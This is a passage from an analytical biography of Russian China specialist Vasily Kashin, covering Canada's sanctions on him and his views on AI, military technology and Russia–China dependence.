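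In a statement printed with the regulations in the Canada Gazette, the government said the amendment had three kinds of target: those involved in moving Ukrainian children to Russia, parts of the Russian nuclear industry, and people who spread disinformation. The statement does not sort the names by group, but Kashin clearly belongs in the last one. According to the government, these people "masquerade as media pundits, journalists and researchers" and use their standing as experts to whitewash Russian lies about the war, at home and in democratic countries. It targeted the institutions that host and support them for the same reason.

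Canada published no evidence specific to Kashin. It gave examples of Russian disinformation in its statement, such as the claim that Ukraine was developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with NATO's help, but did not say that he had repeated any of them. It did not make individual cases against the other listed commentators either, so the omission reveals little about what evidence officials had against him.

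The word "masquerade" fits him badly, because he had been publishing research on the Chinese military for more than a decade, some of it through SIPRI. A better case against him would start with CCEIS, which writes for the Russian government and boasts of thanks from the General Staff. That makes him an adviser to a state at war, which is a different charge from spreading disinformation. Canada said it also wanted to expose "the Kremlin's aggressive policy influencers", but it linked them to disinformation too.

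Canada's sanctions probably had little practical effect on him. Canada said in its statement that it expected the people on the list to have few links with the country. In April 2026, his record in OpenSanctions, a database that companies use to screen customers, still listed only Canada's sanctions.

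## Writings on artificial intelligence, military technology and the Russia–China balance

Kashin's January 2017 brief on the Third Offset Strategy was part of a University of California project on innovation in China. The project received some of its money from the Minerva Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science research. The US Army helped to pay for the brief, which Kashin wrote more than six years before Canada sanctioned him. In five pages, he described how Russian officials and researchers saw America's plans for new weapons, and predicted that those plans would push Russia closer to China.

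### The 2017 brief

The strategy was called the "third" because the United States had twice used technology to make up for the size of Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and later with precision weapons and stealth aircraft. Kashin wrote that Russian researchers had concluded from American sources that the United States mainly wanted to stay ahead of China in the Asia-Pacific, where Chinese weapons were making it harder for American forces to operate. They considered Russia and Iran secondary targets.

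The strategy worried Moscow anyway because it might weaken nuclear stability. Russia's conventional forces were weak, so it relied heavily on its nuclear weapons, and an American breakthrough that made those weapons less useful would hurt it more than most countries. Russian planners also worried about conventional forces, but less. They also feared that Washington would restrict exports of more dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

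Kashin mentioned AI only once in this argument, in a list of technologies that Russia was watching in the United States, alongside robotics, 3D printing, unmanned underwater craft and hypersonic weapons. Among the breakthroughs that mattered most for strategic stability, he put cyber warfare and hypersonic vehicles first and robotic combat systems after them. He thought the effect of "cognition technologies", which presumably overlap with AI, was less clear. This may have been a fair account of Russian thinking at the time, but it soon became outdated. In September 2017 Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

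Kashin found no Russian measure that was mainly a response to the Third Offset. Russia had begun reacting to the strategy's components years earlier, chiefly by building more kinds of nuclear weapon. One was Status-6, an unmanned underwater vehicle with a range of over 10,000 km that could carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. In 2012 Russia also set up the Advanced Research Foundation, loosely modelled on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to fund long-term work on robotics, hypersonics and similar fields.

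In the 1990s and 2000s Russia had sold China weapons and technology for cash. Kashin now saw Russian firms working as subcontractors on Chinese projects, the two countries starting joint projects, and Russia buying important Chinese parts. For example, Chinese diesels had replaced German ones in Russian missile corvettes, and the two space industries were discussing trading Chinese radiation-resistant electronics for Russian rocket engines. If the United States went ahead with the Third Offset, he expected Russia and China to cooperate more on the same technologies, because joining forces might look like the only way to stop the Americans from gaining a decisive lead.

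His trade figures show little of this. He calculated China's share at 15 percent in late 2016, no higher than the figure he gave for 2012, before the break with the West. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers outstanding contracts and the second a year's business, but they don't suggest that China's share was growing. The case for a closer relationship therefore depends on the change in the kind of work.

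It is also hard to say how much the Third Offset contributed to Russian–Chinese cooperation. By Kashin's own account, cooperation was recovering before 2014, and Western sanctions then gave Russia a strong reason to seek Chinese suppliers. Washington also soon dropped the "Third Offset" label. Kashin's forecast about bargaining power is easier to check. He wrote that China's negotiating position had become stronger and Russia's weaker, that China might dominate projects where its money and technology were vital, and that Russia would no longer be able to withhold its intellectual property.

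The biggest civilian project went roughly that way. The two countries had planned to split the $13 billion cost of a wide-body airliner equally, but by 2023 the Chinese manufacturer was developing it as its own C929. In *Shooting Starlink*, Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026) describe secret documents from closed Russian–Chinese military forums. The documents cover a plan to defeat the Starlink satellite network, a joint air and missile defence project, and an exchange of Russian combat experience for Chinese technology. Kashin had named missile defence as a likely area for cooperation. He could hardly have foreseen that combat experience would become one of Russia's main assets, but Russia is offering this experience because China has the better technology, which is roughly the situation he described.

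### Claims about AI and the technology war

Kashin and Tolstukhina discussed AI at more length in an interview about the US–China technology war for RIAC, where Anastasia Tolstukhina was a programme coordinator and website editor. The interview is undated but probably took place between mid-2019 and early 2022. It links to an article on the semiconductor dispute between Japan and South Korea, which began in July 2019, and Kashin advises Russia to keep foreign companies competing in its market, which would have been odd advice after many of them left in 2022. The interview gives his title as director of CCEIS, but this doesn't show that it came after his promotion, because RIAC puts the same title on his articles from 2020, well before he was promoted.

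Tolstukhina asked why politicians paid so much attention to AI, 5G and quantum computing. Kashin answered that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, and that a country strong in AI could use it "to equal benefit" for military, intelligence and civilian purposes. He made the argument more academically in *Военно-промышленное и военно-экономическое измерения американо-китайского соперничества* (2021), an article on the military-industrial side of US–Chinese rivalry. He wrote that military and civilian innovation are so closely integrated that an arms race between the two countries sets off a confrontation across their economies, and that Washington has to try to limit China's access to foreign science.

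Later evidence supports much of this. In an October 2025 study of Chinese procurement documents, summarised in Jamestown's *Technology Archives*, Sunny Cheung found that the Chinese army was adopting domestic AI systems such as DeepSeek, a family of models best known as a chatbot. The study's title also mentions public security systems, so one civilian product was reaching all three of Kashin's groups of users.

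The claim of "equal benefit" is still too strong. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues more narrowly about how easily states can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When they can't, they struggle to tell a rival's commercial progress from rearmament. That can be true even if the benefits are very unequal. A model that drafts staff reports well may be no use for guiding a drone, which needs different data, hardware that works without a connection, and testing against jamming. Kashin's conclusion that AI would become a matter of great-power politics needs only the narrower claim.

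Kashin's account of what drives progress was weaker. He called the leading role of markets and private initiative "liberal mythology" and said a country's survival depended on long-term state programmes. His example was China's 863 Programme for high technology, launched in 1986, which he said was still running in a revised and expanded form. (China merged it into a new national programme in 2016.) He argued that Chinese scientists on such projects did not have to fear that an election would end their funding, whereas American administrations cancelled their predecessors' programmes out of spite.

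State decisions explain progress in weapons better than progress in AI. In *Китай* (2020), an article on China's military and naval rise, Kashin and two HSE colleagues argued that the country's growing military power came from carrying out decisions made in the reform era. It is hard to imagine a private market producing a destroyer fleet. In AI, however, a Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and the strongest models in late 2026 come from American companies. Governments still matter a great deal through chip export controls, research grants and military orders, but they did not choose which companies would lead.

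Kashin also said that the Americans got less for each research dollar than the Chinese and several times less than the Russians, but he gave no figures. Lower Russian salaries would explain part of any gap. The claim also fits poorly with his description of the United States as the "undisputed leader in new technologies", because a cheaper research system that doesn't produce the leading technology is not obviously more efficient.

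Kashin's view of Chinese science has held up less well than his other views. He thought China had lacked the chance to develop independent schools of scientific thought and still relied heavily on borrowing. He said Chinese specialists were good at improving foreign technology, but that the country's huge number of papers and patents overstated the quality of its research, because researchers often produced them only to meet formal requirements.

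Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 and V3 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o at a small fraction of the price. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January. Finding a much cheaper way to do something is a large part of innovation in AI, although one could fit DeepSeek's models into Kashin's account, since OpenAI had released a reasoning model first and DeepSeek made a cheaper one. By late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese, though they were still some months behind the strongest American ones.

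Russian China specialists now also rate Chinese science and technology highly. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Думать по-китайски* (2026), the interviewer assumed that China led the world in publications, including those in the most prestigious journals. Alexei Maslov, who directs the institute where Kashin studied, agreed that the country had made an astonishing breakthrough in just over twenty years. In *Военно-промышленный комплекс (ВПК) Китая* (2025), a chapter from Kashin's former institute at the Academy of Sciences, Pavel Kamennov finds that Chinese military technology matches or approaches world standards. He puts AI first among the dual-use technologies China is trying to develop.

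Kashin knew how quickly such judgments go out of date. In March 2022 a journalist complained to him about bad Chinese headlights. He asked when the journalist had bought them and, on hearing that it was about eight years earlier, replied that this was "a different reality".

Kashin has no known statements on AI safety, loss of control or AI governance, and his known remarks on AI all predate 2024. His most recent comment on digital technology came in a remark to Govorit Moskva about nuclear weapons. He said today's economy is "several orders of magnitude" more vulnerable because all economic activity now depends on moving huge amounts of data, but he did not explain how he would measure this.

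### Defence cooperation before the invasion

On 5 February 2022, the day after Putin met Xi Jinping in Beijing, the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* published an interview in which Kashin told its military correspondent, Olga Bozheva, what Russia and China could offer each other. According to MEMRI's translation, he said China most wanted Russian submarine technology, particularly for nuclear submarines, where its lag behind the United States was its main weakness. He said China was also interested in missile design, and that Russia was ahead in air and missile defence and in some specialised software.

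Russia needed electronic components, machine tools and cheap parts for drones. Kashin said bluntly that China's electronics industry was "way ahead of ours". China was also far ahead in building surface ships and had commissioned eight large destroyers in the previous year, three of which Western navies would call cruisers. AI was not on either country's list of needs.

Kashin thought Russia was too proud to buy from China. During the Syrian campaign, its armed forces went without Chinese drones and lost several years waiting for the Russian Orion. He called this "techno-nationalism", the wish to make everything at home whatever the price, and said it explained why the two countries had never jointly produced a weapon for both their armies. He wanted Russia to decide case by case and at least share research costs with China. His position was more practical than the official one, and the war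 in Ukraine soon showed how much a shortage of drones could matter.

Four years later the official position had moved towards his. In November 2026 Vesti, a Russian state news site, reported that the two countries were moving from arms sales to technological cooperation in space, missile defence and naval forces. Nikolai Vavilov, a China commentator, told Vesti that the joint development of weapons was a breakthrough and that the countries had not worked together so closely before. That is true only of weapons meant for both armies, since Russian designers had been developing weapons for China for decades, including an air-to-air missile based on the Russian R-77.

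Maggard (2026), in *A Marriage of Convenience?*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, treats semiconductor design and manufacturing as an area for near-term cooperation, which fits Kashin's view of what Russia lacked. Radio Svoboda's article on the report is titled *Россия учит Китай управлять дронами* ("Russia is teaching China to operate drones"). In 2022 Kashin had described drones as something Russia needed from China. The trade now seems to run both ways, with parts going to Russia and experience going to China.

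The evidence on submarines is more mixed. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Transferred Non-Nuclear Submarine Technology to China* (2026), Russia gave China technical documents and materials for submarine testing as part of cooperation that began in the 2010s. Kashin was right that China was interested in submarines, but he had said it cared less about the non-nuclear kind. This one case does not show that he was wrong about China's priorities, because any help with nuclear submarines would be kept more secret.

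He had warned about this difficulty. After the United States passed a law in 2017 that threatened buyers of Russian arms with sanctions, Russia and China became much more secretive. Kashin said he did not know what had become of their talks on nuclear power sources for radar satellites. The loss of information was serious for him because he had learned to work from contracts and air-show announcements, as he did when he wrote about the S-400 and the Su-35.

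When Bozheva also asked about a military alliance, Kashin said he expected one only if war with the United States was imminent, since an alliance would damage Russia's relations with India and Vietnam and China's with the European Union. He argued that the two countries did not need one. If Russia held large exercises near NATO's borders at a bad moment for Washington, the Americans would have to send troops to Europe, leaving fewer for a crisis over Taiwan. Russia could do this year after year on its own territory, he said, without going to war with anyone.

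Nineteen days later Russia invaded Ukraine. The argument about exercises was clever because it described a way to burden the United States with almost no sacrifice by Russia. Kashin pointed out the following month that the invasion also tied American forces to Europe. Unlike the exercises, however, it required enormous sacrifices from Russia.

### What China could not replace

A week into the war, Kashin gave a frank interview to *Novaya Gazeta*, an independent Moscow newspaper (MEMRI, *Russian Expert On China Kashin*, 2022). The journalist went through the Western goods Russia was losing and asked whether China could supply them instead.

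| Western goods | Kashin's answer, March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Cars and spare parts | Yes; Chinese makers would come to dominate the market |
| High-speed train maintenance | Probably; China makes similar trains |
| Power-generation equipment | China's position is rather good |
| Oil and gas equipment | Some kinds |
| Medical equipment | China is a major producer, but ask a specialist |
| Airliners and their parts | No; China's aircraft depend even more on foreign parts than Russia's |

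He added that some European equipment would have no Chinese substitute, and that Russia would try to keep buying it in Europe "via some channels". He expected sanctions to affect the defence industry least, because it had been under them for years and would buy more Chinese machinery. That forecast was too optimistic. Maggard, at C4ADS, usually studies the illicit networks that supply Russian arms makers with restricted technology, and those networks would have little business if China could provide everything.

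The forecast about cars was good, as Chinese brands had more than half of new-car sales in Russia by 2023. The broader forecast about trade was also good. Before the war Kashin had expected China to need about ten years to match the European Union as a trading partner, but he now thought Russia would turn completely towards China within a year or two. He warned that China would become the only buyer for many Russian goods and be able to dictate prices. It might also use economic pressure to influence Russia's foreign policy, though he did not expect it to meddle in domestic politics. He agreed with the journalist's suggestion that China was the only country to gain from the war, and said that events guaranteed its victory in the new Cold War.

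This was a remarkable thing for the head of a centre that advises the Russian government to say in the first days of a war. His academic writing was more restrained. In *Россия, Китай и украинский кризис* (2022), published in *Russia in Global Affairs*, he called the war and the West's "total economic blockade" the biggest shock to world politics since at least the end of the Cold War, and expected Russia's whole economic model to change.

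By 2024 the language had softened further. PIR Center's *Chapter 10. Russia and China* (2024), which is very probably by Kashin because RIAC lists a piece with the same title under his name, describes the relationship as "a rather close interdependence". It notes that Russia became China's fastest-growing trade partner among the major economies. But "dependence", his word in 2022, fits the trade figures better, since trade between the two countries in 2023 came to about $240 billion, roughly a third of Russia's foreign trade and about 4 percent of China's.

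### Dependence on Chinese AI

In the RIAC interview Kashin had wanted to avoid this outcome in technology. He said that most countries would have to choose between Western and Chinese systems, and that manufacturers on both sides cooperated with their own countries' intelligence services, so the choice was partly about which side's spying to accept. Russia could not make everything itself, he argued. Even with its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, it had a market of only about 180 million people, too small for many projects to be profitable. He proposed concentrating money on the most important fields, bringing in foreign partners within reason, and in the meantime keeping several foreign suppliers competing so that none could dictate terms to Russia.

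The plan depended on Western companies staying. Once they left, Russia could still follow his advice to concentrate its resources, but it had lost most of the competition that was supposed to protect it. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* finds that a decade of trying to replace American technology has achieved little. Russian software costs more than its Western equivalents, domestic chips lag behind, and Russian AI increasingly relies on Chinese models.

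Kashin had also said that Russia was making breakthroughs in AI, without naming any. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) is much gloomier. It begins with Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, who in May 2024 attacked Yandex's voice assistant Alice for refusing to answer a question about monuments to a Ukrainian nationalist, and hinted that the company's managers should be declared foreign agents. This is a fairly crude Russian example of the interference in specialists' work for which Kashin had criticised American politicians.

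China releases many of its best AI models openly, a policy that Vedomosti's *Какой искусственный интеллект Китай подает миру* (2026) credits with helping it gain a foothold in the Global South. A Russian company that has downloaded one of these models can keep running and adapting it even if relations with China sour, so Beijing has less immediate leverage than it would over aircraft parts or machine tools. But the company can't count on getting the next version or the chips to run it.

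Maslov described a slower danger in November 2026, when he told Vesti that China wanted to spread its own AI standards through groups such as BRICS, much as the United States had once set the standards for computer interfaces. He said that other countries understood this would tie them to China, and that Russia badly needed its own models. Kashin had given similar advice on technology in general, when Russia still had more than one supplier to choose from.
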